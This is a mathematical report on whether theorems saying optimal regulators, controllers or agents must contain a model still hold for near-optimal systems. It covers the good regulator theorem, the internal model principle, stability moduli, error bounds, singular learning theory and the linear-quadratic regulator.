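# Near-optimal versions of theorems that say capable systems must contain a model

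## What the exact theorems prove and why near-optimality is a separate question

Several sciences have theorems showing that any system that performs to a certain standard must have a certain structure. This report calls them structural necessity theorems. The structure is usually a model, meaning something in the system that corresponds to the world outside it. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, has a theorem of this kind about regulators, which are systems that act to hold some outcome steady against disturbances. Control engineering has one about controllers that follow a signal without error, and research on artificial agents has recently added results about agents that pursue many goals.

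Such theorems are appealing because performance is easier to observe than internal workings. Someone who measures how well a brain or an AI system does its job could learn something about its insides without opening it. But the classic theorems assume the best achievable performance, or an error of exactly zero, and real systems fall somewhat short of both.

### The three theorems

The oldest of these theorems is the good regulator theorem. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a system and a regulator, where the system's state and the regulator's action together determine an outcome. They counted a regulator as successful when the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible. Entropy is zero when the outcome never varies, and it grows as outcomes become more varied and more evenly spread. They proved that the simplest of the most successful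 regulators always responds to the same state with the same action, and they called such a regulator a model of the system. The result covers only the simplest regulators because one that chooses randomly between two equally good actions can be just as successful. Conant and Ashby acknowledged this and set such regulators aside as unnecessarily complex.

The internal model principle of control theory uses a more demanding idea of a model. *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (Francis and Wonham, 1975) shows what a controller for a linear system with several inputs and outputs needs if it is to keep regulating its output when the system's parameters change slightly. It needs feedback of the regulated quantity and, inside the feedback loop, a model of the dynamics that generate the outside signals. For example, a car's cruise control on a long, even slope faces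 a constant disturbance. The simplest possible dynamics, a quantity that keeps its value, generate a constant signal. The matching internal model is an integrator, a component that adds up past error and holds the total once the error is zero. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) proves a version that uses only sets and functions and does not assume linearity. According to a forum post, *Seven ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle* (2025), the regulator's action in the good regulator theorem depends on the environment's state, whereas a controller that meets the internal model principle also tracks how that state evolves.

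The claim that capable agents contain world models rests on two recent results. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, considered an agent that makes one decision in an environment of interacting variables, where the decision does not alter the variables that matter for the agent's reward. Someone then changes the environment, for instance by forcing a variable to a certain value, and tells the agent what has changed. If the agent responds optimally to every change in a large set, then for almost all such tasks its choices determine the causal model of the variables that bear on its reward, meaning which variables influence which others and with what probabilities. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, varied the goals instead of the environment. Their agent acts step by step in a fully visible environment with finitely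 many states, and each goal consists of n sub-goals to achieve in order, where n is called the goal depth. They proved that the agent's choices determine an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, which are the chances that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. The approximation improves as n grows and as the agent fails less often. Depth matters because, as they also proved, an agent can be optimal at goals that concern only the next step while its choices reveal nothing about those probabilities.

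### Falling slightly short

The standard measure of a shortfall is regret, which is the best possible system's score on a task minus the actual system's score. The score can be an expected reward, a probability of success or some other stated quantity, and a later section shows how much this choice matters. A system is near-optimal when its regret stays within a stated bound. Richens and colleagues use a relative form of regret, the failure rate δ. If the best possible agent would reach a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must reach it with probability at least 0.72. When a system faces many tasks, worst-case regret is the largest regret on any of them and average regret is the mean.

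Even if every optimal system must have some structure, a nearly optimal system need not come close to having it. Suppose a heating controller has two settings, low and high. The weather is mild on 99 days in 100 and frosty on the other, in random order. A day counts as a success if the controller chooses low in mild weather or high in frost. An optimal controller succeeds every day, so its setting must match the weather. This gives a small exact theorem that every optimal controller's setting reveals the weather. A controller that is always set to low succeeds on 99 days in 100, so its regret is 0.01, but its setting reveals nothing about the weather.

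The example also shows how much the kind of regret matters. If each type of weather counts as a separate task, the controller that is stuck on low has an average regret of 0.01, because frosty days are rare, but a worst-case regret of 1.

Let the stability modulus ω(r) be the greatest distance from the required structure that a system can have while its regret is at most r. An exact theorem establishes only that ω(0) = 0. It does not determine whether ω(0.001) is tiny or as large as possible, so a near-optimal version of the theorem needs a separate argument. For the heating controller, the distance can be defined as the probability that it chooses the wrong setting in frost. A controller that sometimes chooses at random can make all of its mistakes on frosty days, so ω(r) = 100r up to a regret of 0.01, and ω(r) = 1 from there on. The factor 100 is one divided by the frequency of frost. With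 frost on one day in 10,000, the factor would be 10,000, and a controller could ignore the weather altogether with a regret of only 0.0001.

### How the structure can fail

In the most favourable case, the structure degrades at a known rate as the agent's regret grows. Richens and Everitt proved a result of this kind alongside their exact theorem. If the agent's regret is at most δ after every change to the environment, the probabilities in the recovered causal model differ from the true ones by at most γ(δ), which is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. This γ bounds the stability modulus for the numerical part of the model. They also proved a converse, that an approximate causal model with small errors is enough to find policies whose regret grows in proportion to those errors. As the rare frost example shows, a bound with a known rate can still be too weak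 to be useful if its constant is large.

Some parts of a model are either present or absent, and these tend to disappear when the permitted regret reaches a threshold. For example, a heating controller that never acts at random must turn up the heat in frost if its regret is below 0.01, but need not at 0.01. The arrows in a causal model, which record that one variable influences another, behave similarly. Richens and Everitt found that above zero regret, some weak causal relations may be impossible to detect from the agent's choices, so the recovered diagram can lack some of the true arrows. An agent can ignore an influence whenever doing so adds less than the permitted regret.

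Sometimes the structure is required only when regret is exactly zero. A familiar example from the internal model principle is a controller with no integrator, which pushes back in proportion to the present error. In the simplest textbook loop, a constant disturbance that would shift the output by 1 leaves an error of 1/(1 + K), where K is the loop gain, the strength of the push. A gain of 99 leaves an error of 0.01, and a gain of 999 leaves 0.001. No finite gain brings the error to zero, so zero error requires an integrator, but a controller without one can meet any tolerance above zero. Wonham notes that error feedback by itself needs high gain to make the error small. The modulus ω(r) is therefore zero at r = 0 and takes its greatest value for every r above zero. This would change if the gain were limited, because a controller without an integrator could then reduce the error only so far.

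Whether there is a threshold can depend on how many environments a theorem has to cover. The heating controller has a threshold for any particular frequency of frost, but no single threshold works for every frequency. For any regret bound above zero, frost can be so rare that the controller can ignore it and stay within the bound.

### Two meanings of "contains a model"

So far "structure" has mostly meant a pattern in what a system does. Many readers of these theorems instead take it to mean a part inside the system that stands for part of the world, and a system can have one without the other.

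A system contains a model at the level of behaviour if someone could compute the model from the system's responses. Richens and colleagues prove a result of this type. Their procedure takes only the agent's policy, poses many goals to it and works out the transition probabilities from the choices it makes. They describe learning such a policy as "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model. They also note that the proof establishes that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses one to plan. A table that listed the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem as well as an agent that thinks ahead.

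A system contains a model at the level of mechanism if some identifiable part of it, such as a memory register or a pattern of activity in a neural network, represents something outside the system and affects its behaviour. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, look for such models. They typically fit a map from a network's internal activity to features of the world, then alter the activity and check whether the behaviour changes as if the world had changed. A behavioural theorem implies that the information is somewhere in the activity, because the policy is a function of the activity. But the information may be in a form that no one would recognise as a model, or that the network never uses as one.

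The good regulator theorem is also a result about behaviour, despite its title. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) restates it as the claim that every optimal regulator without needless randomness is equivalent to one that first reconstructs the system's state and then chooses an action from it. A regulator can meet this condition without reconstructing anything. The theorem's definition of a model is also loose. The regulator in the proof sees the system's state directly, so one that copied the state to its output would count as a model. Richens and colleagues point out that a regulator that took the same action in every state would too.

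The internal model principle comes closer to describing a mechanism, since it places particular dynamics inside the controller. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that this is still not enough, because the definitions behind both theorems also fit systems that use no internal model. On his account, a real model has to make predictions that represent variables in the target system in a way the agent can use.

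Wentworth also gives conditions under which a regulator must store a model. The regulator receives some information, keeps a summary of it in memory, and only later learns which decision it faces. Suppose it decides optimally, its memory holds as little as optimal decisions allow, and for any two different beliefs about the system, at least one possible decision requires different actions. The memory must then correspond exactly to the regulator's probabilities for the state of the system, given what it has observed. This result assumes exactly optimal decisions and exactly minimal memory. With a little regret allowed, the regulator could merge beliefs that seldom require different actions, and with some spare memory it could keep details it doesn't need.

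### Kwa's question

Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) names a wider family of results, which describe what kinds of agent a process such as natural selection, machine-learning training or economic competition will favour across a broad class of environments. Wentworth counts the good regulator theorem among them. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, asked on an online forum whether approximate versions of such theorems exist. He had not seen anyone discuss them, thought they might be easy to prove, and wanted versions whose assumptions and conclusions would fit real humans, companies, animals and machine-learning systems.

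Kwa offered three conjectures. For the good regulator theorem, he proposed that any approximately optimal regulator is equivalent to something that approximately models variables in its environment. The word "equivalent" makes this a claim about behaviour. The heating controller shows that a proof would have to specify how closely the approximation must hold in rare states. Another conjecture concerned the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, conditions on preferences that make an agent act as if it maximised expected utility. Kwa suggested that an agent satisfying a weakened form of these axioms would closely fit a standard model of imperfect choice, in which the agent is exponentially more likely to choose better options. The nearest existing work he knew of was on logical inductors, procedures that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time.

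His remaining conjecture was about the Kelly criterion, the rule for how much of one's wealth to stake on a repeated bet so that wealth grows fastest in the long run. Kwa proposed that anyone whose strategy differs from the Kelly strategy by at least ε will almost surely fall behind a Kelly bettor, at a rate that depends on ε. For a single repeated bet, the proof is a short calculation. If the bet pays even money and wins 60% of the time, the Kelly stake is 20% of one's wealth. Someone who stakes 10% loses about a quarter of the long-run growth rate, while someone who stakes 19% loses only about a quarter of one per cent. The error in the stake is ten times smaller, but the loss is about a hundred times smaller. A bettor can therefore lose very little growth while using a noticeably different stake from the best one.

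## How far a near-optimal solution can lie from an optimal one

The Kelly bettor's situation is common in optimisation problems, and mathematicians have worked out when it arises and how far a near-optimal solution can then lie from the best one. Their theory starts from a set of candidate solutions and a loss to be minimised. For a structural necessity theorem, the candidates are all the systems that could do the task, and the loss is their regret. The tolerance ε is the largest regret allowed. If every optimal system has some structure, then a system within distance d of an optimal one is also within d of having that structure. A bound on the distance between near-optimal and optimal systems therefore turns a theorem about optimal systems into one about near-optimal systems.

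### Well-posed problems

*Generic Well-Posedness in Minimization Problems* (Ioffe and Lucchetti, 2005) gives the definition of well-posedness that Tykhonov introduced in the 1960s. A problem is well-posed in this sense if it has exactly one optimal candidate and any sequence of candidates whose loss approaches the minimum also approaches that candidate.

Furi and Vignoli gave a criterion for well-posedness. If the set of candidates has no missing limit points and the loss never jumps up at a limit, the problem is well-posed exactly when the diameter of the near-optimal set, the greatest distance between two of its members, shrinks to zero with the tolerance. If the diameter did not shrink, one could pick better and better candidates that all stayed some fixed distance from the optimum, which well-posedness rules out. Conversely, the near-optimal sets are nested and closed, so if their diameters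 shrink to zero, they have exactly one point in common, which is the optimum. *A New Notion of Tykhonov Well-Posedness for Optimization Problems* (Chen, Hoang and Long, 2023) proves a generalised version of the criterion.

Most regulators can't be expected to have a single optimum, since two actions can be equally good. Ioffe and Lucchetti also define an extended form of well-posedness that allows many optimal candidates. It requires only that every sequence of candidates whose performance approaches the optimum has a subsequence that converges to one of them. *Well-posed optimization problems* (Dontchev and Zolezzi, 1993) covers these notions and their applications to optimal control.

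The same theory covers a system that is exactly optimal for a slightly different goal. If two losses differ by at most η on every candidate, the best candidate under one has a regret of at most 2η under the other, because the losses can differ by η on that candidate and by another η on the other loss's best candidate. A theorem with tolerance 2η therefore applies to it.

### The compactness argument

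A set is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. In ordinary finite-dimensional space, the compact sets are the closed and bounded ones. If an agent has finitely many possible observations and actions, its policies that depend only on the current observation form a compact set, because each one is a finite list of probabilities.

Suppose that the set of candidates is compact and the loss is continuous. For any distance d > 0, the candidates that lie at least d from every optimal one form a closed subset of a compact set, so by a theorem of Weierstrass the loss reaches a minimum on them. None of these candidates is optimal, so that minimum exceeds the optimal loss by some amount g(d) > 0. Every candidate with a regret below g(d) must therefore lie within d of an optimal one, which means that the stability modulus ω(ε) goes to zero as ε does.

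This is a weak kind of tolerant theorem. It applies to any exact theorem about a fixed task with compact candidates and continuous performance, but it gives no formula for g(d), which could be 0.1 or 10⁻¹⁰⁰. It also treats one task at a time, so it does not guarantee one tolerance for all tasks. No single tolerance works for the heating controller at every frequency of frost, because the positive frequencies can approach zero without reaching it and so do not form a compact set. Adding the frequency zero would restore compactness, but a controller that ignores frost would count as optimal at that frequency.

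Near-optimal solutions can lie far from every optimal one even when the optimal solutions form a compact set. Take the loss x²/(1 + x⁴) on the whole number line. Its only minimum is at x = 0, where the loss is zero. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the near-optimal points include those within about 0.01 of zero, but also every x beyond about 100 in either direction. A smaller tolerance pushes the second group further away without removing it. The argument fails for the controller without an integrator in the same way, since its gain can grow without limit. A cap on the gain makes the set of controllers compact again.

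A similar failure can occur in infinitely many dimensions even when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped). Ioffe and Lucchetti note that a convex loss with a single minimum is always well-posed in finite dimensions but not always in infinite ones. Suppose a system has infinitely many adjustable settings, and an error of size 1 in setting number n adds 1/n² to the loss. The best system has no errors. A system whose only error is of size 1 in setting 100 has a regret of 0.0001 but lies at distance 1 from the best one. If the error is in setting 1,000 instead, the regret falls to 0.000001 and the distance is still 1. One could choose a measure of distance that gives later settings less and less weight, which would make a bounded range of settings compact. Near-optimal systems would then be close to the best one, but only because errors in the later settings would hardly count as distance.

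Ioffe and Lucchetti also survey results in which well-posed problems are typical. One of these, due to Deville, Godefroy and Zizler, shows that in a broad class of spaces, an arbitrarily small change to the loss can make a problem well-posed, provided the loss is bounded below and never jumps up at a limit. But near-optimal solutions to a well-posed problem can still lie far from the optimum. For example, if all systems perform equally well, changing the loss of each by at most 0.001 can create a unique optimum, but every system's loss is still within 0.002 of the lowest.

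### Properties that nearby solutions lack

A system can be very close to an optimal one and still lack the property that the exact theorem establishes. Suppose no optimal heating controller ever chooses the wrong setting in frost. A controller that chooses it with probability 1 in 1,000 has a regret of 0.00001, but it is not deterministic. However small the tolerance, some near-optimal controllers act at random.

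A property shared by every optimal controller carries over to near-optimal ones if small changes to a controller cannot destroy it. If every optimal controller has a gain above 0.5, the compactness argument gives a tolerance below which every near-optimal controller does too. If every optimal controller acts differently in two particular states, near-optimal ones will at least have different action probabilities there. But if every optimal controller acts identically in two states, a near-optimal one can treat them slightly differently. The good regulator theorem's conclusion, that the same state always receives the same action, can fail in the same way. So can the internal model principle's conclusion that the controller contains an integrator, because an integrator with any leak is no longer an integrator. A near-optimal version of either theorem has to replace the exact conclusion with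 a quantitative one, such as that a second action has a small probability or that the leak is slow.

### Rates

To find a rate, one needs to know how fast the loss rises with distance from the optimal solutions. Suppose that a candidate at distance d from the nearest optimal one always has a regret of at least c·dᵖ, for some positive constants c and p. If its regret is at most ε, then c·dᵖ ≤ ε, so

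d ≤ (ε/c)^(1/p).

Optimisation theorists call such inequalities error bounds. Nguyen traces them back to the 1950s in *A stroll in the jungle of error bounds* (2017). When p = 1, the minimum is sharp, like the bottom of a V, and the modulus is linear. When p = 2, the loss has quadratic growth and the modulus is a square root. *Faster Subgradient Methods for Functions with Hölderian Growth* (2017) uses the exponent 1/p to classify problems. The table gives the modulus for four losses on the interval from −1 to 1, each with its only minimum at zero.

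| Loss | Modulus ω(ε) | Greatest distance at ε = 0.0001 | Greatest distance at ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| absolute value of x | ε | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| x² | √ε | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| x⁴ | ε^(1/4) | 0.1 | 0.032 |
| e^(−1/x²), taken as 0 at x = 0 | 1/√ln(1/ε) | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Halving the possible distance requires halving the regret in the first row, dividing it by 4 in the second and by 16 in the third. In the last row, a regret of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ still allows a distance of 0.066.

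Sharp minima are common when a system chooses among finitely many actions. Nguyen recounts Hoffman's 1952 theorem that if a point violates a system of linear equations and inequalities, its distance from the nearest solution is at most a constant times the size of the violation. Suppose the loss and the constraints on the candidates are linear. The optimal candidates are then those that satisfy the constraints and one further inequality, that the loss is at most its minimum. A candidate whose loss is within ε of the minimum can violate only that inequality, by at most ε, so it lies within a constant times ε of an optimal candidate.

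The heating controller is a linear case, because the expected regret of a single decision is linear in the probabilities of the actions. If a wrong action has regret g in a situation with frequency q, each unit of probability given to it adds qg to the expected regret, so a controller with regret at most ε can give it a probability of at most ε/(qg). With q = 0.01 and g = 1, this bound is 100ε, which gives the factor of 100 from the previous section. Richens and Everitt's bound for agents in changed environments is also linear when the regret is small. Entropy, the measure of success in the good regulator theorem, rises more steeply than a linear loss as the outcome starts to vary.

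Outside the linear case, a theorem that Łojasiewicz proved in 1959 gives a power law for a wide class of losses. On a compact set, the inequality above holds for some c and p if the loss is a polynomial or, more generally, if it is continuous and subanalytic, which roughly means that one can build it from convergent power series. The last loss in the table is outside this class because near zero it is flatter than any power of x. *Sharpness, Restart and Acceleration* (2017) points out that the theorem's proof is far from constructive, so the constants are usually unknown except in special cases such as strongly convex losses.

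The unknown exponent can be very large, even for a simple formula. Consider ten variables between −1 and 1 and the loss

x₁² + (x₁ − x₂²)² + (x₂ − x₃²)² + … + (x₉ − x₁₀²)².

This is a polynomial of degree 4, and it is zero only when every variable is zero. If x₁₀ = t, x₉ = t², x₈ = t⁴ and so on, every bracket is zero and the loss is x₁², which equals t¹⁰²⁴. At t = 0.99 the loss is about 0.00003, yet x₁₀ is almost as far from its optimal value as the interval permits. With three variables instead of ten, the exponent would be 8. This chain is artificial, but it shows that a power law alone is a weak guarantee when a system has many parameters that affect performance only through one another.

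### Two losses compared

The losses x² + y² and x²y² show how much near-optimal sets can differ. Let x and y range over the square from −1 to 1 and set the tolerance at 0.0001. Under the first loss, the near-optimal points form a disc of radius 0.01 around the only optimum, (0, 0). The disc has an area of about 0.000314, which is about 0.008% of the square's area of 4.

The second loss is zero whenever x or y is zero, so its optimal points fill both axes. It can be read as the squared error of a tiny neural network that multiplies its input by x and then by y when the right output is always zero. A point is near-optimal if the product xy is at most 0.01 in size. These points cover an area of 4 × 0.01 × (1 + ln 100), or about 0.224, which is 5.6% of the square and about 700 times the share under the first loss. The distance from a point to the nearest optimum is the smaller of the sizes of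 x and y. Among near-optimal points, this distance is at most 0.1, which it reaches at the four points where x and y both have size 0.1. The modulus is √ε for the first loss and ε^(1/4) for the second.

The second problem is well-posed only in the extended sense. Two of its exact optima, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), are 2 apart, so knowing that a solution is near-optimal does little to identify it. A theorem can still describe a property that all the solutions share, because every optimal point has at least one coordinate equal to zero, and every near-optimal point has at least one coordinate no larger than 0.1 in absolute value.

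Machine-learning researchers call the near-optimal models for a task its Rashomon set. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the number of such models from how much they differ in their predictions and in the input features they rely on. It also distinguishes the full set from the part a particular training procedure reaches. Repeated training runs can therefore show that near-optimal models differ, but if the resulting models all agree, the rest of the set may still contain models that differ from them.

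### The volume law

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how much of the parameter space is near-optimal. It is meant for models in which many different parameter values produce the same behaviour. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) explains that older statistical theory breaks down for models with hidden variables or layers. In a trained deep network, the loss curves upwards in far fewer directions than there are parameters.

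Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters near a minimum whose loss is within ε of it. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapt Watanabe's result to the neighbourhood of a single minimum. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln(1/ε))^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant, λ is a rational number that they call the local learning coefficient, and m is a positive whole number called the multiplicity. When m = 1 the logarithm drops out. Dividing the tolerance by 2 then divides the volume by 2 to the power λ, so λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify a near-optimal solution when the permitted error halves. If the loss is an ordinary bowl in d parameters, λ is d/2. For neural networks and other singular models, *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) gives d/2 as an upper limit. A smaller λ means that more of the space is near-optimal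 at small tolerances.

For x² + y² the volume is exactly πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. For x²y² it is 4√ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)), so λ = ½ and m = 2. The logarithm comes from the point where the two axes cross. The law holds only in the limit of small ε, and its error at a given tolerance can be substantial. For x²y² at a tolerance of 0.0001, the leading term alone gives 4.6% of the square, while the true share is 5.6%. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) criticizes Watanabe's formula for how well a model explains a sample of data on similar grounds, because the formula's remainder term is not explicitly bounded at any finite sample size.

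Lau and colleagues also estimate λ for real networks by making small random changes to trained parameters and measuring how much the loss rises. They trained an image-recognition network with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum (how much each update keeps the direction of earlier ones). Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum gave lower estimates of λ and better accuracy on new images. Most of the training losses were nearly zero, so comparing those losses would hardly distinguish the networks.

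However, λ does not measure distance to an optimum. On the same square, the losses x²y² and x² (with y left free) both have λ = ½, but at a tolerance of 0.0001, near-optimal points can be 0.1 away from the nearest optimum under x²y² and at most 0.01 away under x². λ measures how easily a random search would find a near-optimal solution, while a structural necessity theorem has to cover every near-optimal solution, including the rare ones.

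### A controller with every constant equal to 1

The stability modulus can be calculated exactly for the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory. The system's state changes linearly, and the cost is the sum over time of the squares of the state and the control action. In the simplest case, the state x and the action u are single numbers, the state starts at 1, each step costs x² + u², and the next state is x + u. The best controller has the form u = −kx, where k is a fixed gain.

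With gain k, the state shrinks by a factor of 1 − k at each step. Summing the costs gives

C(k) = (1 + k²) / (k(2 − k)) for k between 0 and 2,

and an infinite cost for any other gain. The optimal cost P satisfies an equation known as the Riccati equation, which here reduces to P² = P + 1. So P is about 1.618, and the optimal gain k* = P/(1 + P) is about 0.618. A gain of 0.7 costs 1.637, which is 1.2% more than the optimum. A gain of 0.5 costs 1.667, or 3% more.

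Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, prove an exact formula for the difference in cost between any two gains with finite cost. It has one term proportional to the difference in gain and another proportional to its square. When one of the gains is optimal, the first term vanishes. In the simple case, this leaves

C(k) − C(k*) = (1 + P) · S(k) · (k − k*)²,

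where S(k) = 1/(k(2 − k)) is the sum of the squared states that the controller passes through. For k = 0.5 the right-hand side is 2.618 × 1.333 × 0.0139, or 0.0486, which is exactly the extra cost. The starting state alone contributes 1 to S(k), so S(k) is never less than 1. Hence the gain error is at most the square root of the extra cost divided by 2.618, which is 0.618 times the square root of the extra cost. This is a square-root modulus with a known constant, and it holds at every distance from the optimum.

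For systems with several states and actions, the gain becomes a matrix K and the identity becomes

C(K) − C(K*) = Tr[Σ_K (K − K*)ᵀ (R + BᵀPB)(K − K*)].

Here Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, Σ_K sums the outer product of each visited state with itself, R sets the cost of actions, B describes their effect on the state, and P now stands for the matrix of optimal costs. Fazel and colleagues assume that the starting states vary in every direction, which guarantees that the visited states do too. Without an assumption like this, the system might never enter certain states, and a controller could have any gain for them without changing its total cost.

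An observer can also infer a property of the system from the gain. Suppose the observer knows the costs, assumes that the controller is exactly optimal, and believes that the next state is ax + u for some unknown number a. A gain of 0.618 then gives the correct value, a = 1, while a gain of 0.7 gives about 1.10 and a gain of 0.5 gives about 0.85. The controller with a gain of 0.7 costs only 1.2% more than the optimal one, yet it acts as though the state would grow by about 10% at every step without control, when in fact it would stay the same. An extra cost of 1% allows errors of about 9% in the inferred value of a, and the extra cost must fall to about 0.01% to bring those errors below 1%.

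## The good regulator theorem when the outcome is not perfectly steady

The cost of the linear-quadratic regulator curves upwards from a single best gain, so a cost close to the minimum guarantees a gain close to the best one. Conant and Ashby instead measure success by the entropy of the outcome, which is concave. A regulator that chooses at random between two rules of behaviour has an entropy at least as high as the average of the two rules' entropies. The lowest entropy therefore always occurs at an extreme, where a regulator follows one fixed rule. The proof of the good regulator theorem depends on this concavity, and so does what remains of the theorem when the entropy is slightly above the minimum.

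### The proof

Conant and Ashby mention three ways to judge a regulator. One can ask whether the outcome stays within a set of good events, whether its typical deviation on some numerical scale is small, or whether its entropy is small. They chose entropy because it also applies to outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl. If each outcome z has probability p(z), the entropy in bits is

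H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

The system's states occur with fixed probabilities. In each state the regulator takes an action, possibly at random, and the state and the action together determine the outcome.

The main step is a lemma that if a regulator minimises the entropy of the outcome, all the actions it ever takes in a given state lead to the same outcome. Suppose that in some state it sometimes takes an action leading to outcome z₁ and sometimes one leading to a different outcome z₂. Moving a little probability from one action to the other raises the total probability of one outcome and lowers that of the other by the same amount. If the move favours whichever outcome is already more probable, the outcome distribution becomes more uneven and its entropy falls, so the regulator did not minimise entropy.

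The lemma still allows random choice among actions that lead to the same outcome, so the theorem must separately require simplicity. For each state, Conant and Ashby keep one of these equivalent actions and give it probability 1, which leaves the entropy unchanged and makes the action a function of the state.

### Objections to the exact theorem

The function can be constant. Suppose the heating controller has a third setting, off, which leaves the house cold in all weather. A controller that is always off produces the same outcome every day, so the outcome's entropy is zero, and the controller never acts at random. It therefore meets both of Conant and Ashby's conditions and counts as a model of the weather, although its setting carries no information about the weather.

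The same controller illustrates a second objection, that low entropy does not guarantee success. Entropy depends only on how much the outcome varies, not on whether anyone wants that outcome. Harwood, who extends the theorem in the forum post *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, accepts that low entropy is often necessary for achieving a goal but not sufficient.

A regulator that only corrects errors must let some errors happen, so its outcome always varies a little. Conant and Ashby distinguish this kind of regulator from one that senses the cause of a disturbance. Their example is a cow, whose brain makes the body generate more heat after the blood has cooled, but whose skin can also detect cold air and trigger the same response before the blood cools. They concentrated on regulators that sense the cause. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), a paper on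 world models in neural networks, gives the unrealistic premises of their theorem as one reason it does not seem immediately useful there.

### A small entropy gap

Conant and Ashby did not consider regulators whose entropy is slightly above the minimum. The derivation in this subsection is original and not a published result.

Return to the heating controller with two settings, and let frost occur on one day in 400, a probability of 0.0025. The house is comfortable when the setting matches the weather, hot when the setting is high in mild weather, and cold when it is low in frost. A controller that always matches the weather has an entropy of zero. One that is always set to low gives a comfortable house on 399 days in 400 and a cold one on the other, so its entropy is

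−0.0025 log₂ 0.0025 − 0.9975 log₂ 0.9975 ≈ 0.025 bits.

With a tolerance of 0.0253 bits, then, a controller can ignore frost and still be near-optimal. A controller that always chooses the wrong setting is also near-optimal, because it makes the house hot on 399 days and cold on the other, which gives the same entropy as ignoring frost. A near-optimal controller can therefore differ from the optimal one every day.

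Below that tolerance, the theorem degrades gradually. With finitely many states and actions, a regulator that acts at random behaves exactly like one that draws a deterministic rule by lot each time, where a deterministic rule assigns one action to each state. By concavity, its entropy is at least the average entropy of the rules in the lottery. Let g be the difference between the minimum entropy and the lowest entropy of any rule that misses the minimum. If the rules that miss the minimum have a combined probability w in the lottery, the regulator's entropy exceeds the minimum by at least wg. A regulator whose entropy is within ε of the minimum therefore satisfies

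w ≤ ε/g.

For the heating controller, g is 0.0252 bits, because all three of the other rules have that entropy. With a tolerance of 0.001 bits, the controller can follow one of them at most 4% of the time. A direct calculation gives a tighter limit, allowing the controller to choose the wrong setting on at most 2.6% of frosty days, or on about 0.0065% of mild ones. Small deviations add so much entropy because they introduce an outcome that did not occur before. If one outcome was certain, giving a new one a small probability δ adds about δ log₂(1/δ) + 1.44δ bits, so the entropy added per mistake is highest when mistakes are rarest.

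The near-optimal regulators can therefore form several separate groups. Random deviation from an optimal regulator quickly raises the entropy, but a very different deterministic rule can have almost the same entropy. At a tolerance of 0.0253 bits, both the controller that is always right and the one that is always wrong are near-optimal, while a controller that chooses between the two rules by tossing a coin each day has an entropy of just over 1 bit. Conant and Ashby noticed that very different outcome distributions can share the minimal entropy, but assumed otherwise to keep the proof short. Their exact theorem holds without the assumption, but a near-optimal version has to account for every rule whose entropy is close to the minimum. With 20 states and 3 actions there are about 3.5 billion deterministic rules, so g can be extremely small.

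The loss from ignoring a rare state also depends on how much the outcome already varies. Suppose that power cuts leave the house cold on 40% of days whatever the controller does. The best controller then keeps the house comfortable on 60% of days, and one that ignores frost leaves it cold on a few more days. The table compares the losses, with the frequency of frost measured only over days without a power cut.

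| Frequency of frost | Extra entropy if the outcome is otherwise steady (bits) | Extra entropy with power cuts on 40% of days (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 0.029 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.0055 |
| 0.0025 | 0.025 | 0.0014 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.0006 |

With power cuts, ignoring a state of probability 0.0025 raises the entropy by about a seventeenth as much as before, because moving probability between two common outcomes hardly changes it. The same tolerance therefore forces much less structure on a regulator whose outcome is already unsteady.

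The simplicity requirement has no such tolerance. Suppose the high setting can use either a gas heater or an electric one, and both warm the house equally well. If a controller tosses a coin between them in every frost, its action is not a function of the weather. The entropy of the outcome is still exactly zero, so no performance requirement can exclude this controller.

One could instead treat simplicity as a matter of degree and require that the entropy of the action, given the state, be at most κ bits. The probability of the regulator's most common action in each state, averaged over states, is then at least 2^(−κ), or about 0.93 for κ = 0.1. This bound follows from the limit on randomness alone, so it holds for bad regulators too. A random regulator is a lottery over deterministic rules, and because entropy is concave, at least one of those rules gives an outcome entropy no higher than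 the regulator's own. A designer can therefore replace any random regulator with a deterministic one without increasing the outcome entropy, whether or not the original is near-optimal. This does not show that an existing regulator is deterministic.

### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* avoids some of these difficulties by having the regulator maximise expected utility and store a summary of its observations before it knows which decision it will face. The smallest summary that allows optimal decisions matches the regulator's beliefs about the system.

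The proof works in both directions. If two observations lead to the same beliefs, the regulator faces the same decision problem after each. Wentworth assumes for simplicity that the optimal strategy is unique, so the regulator acts identically after both, and the smallest memory does not distinguish them. If two observations lead to different beliefs, Wentworth's conditions guarantee that some later decision requires different actions, so the memory must distinguish them. A constant regulator no longer qualifies unless its observations never change its beliefs.

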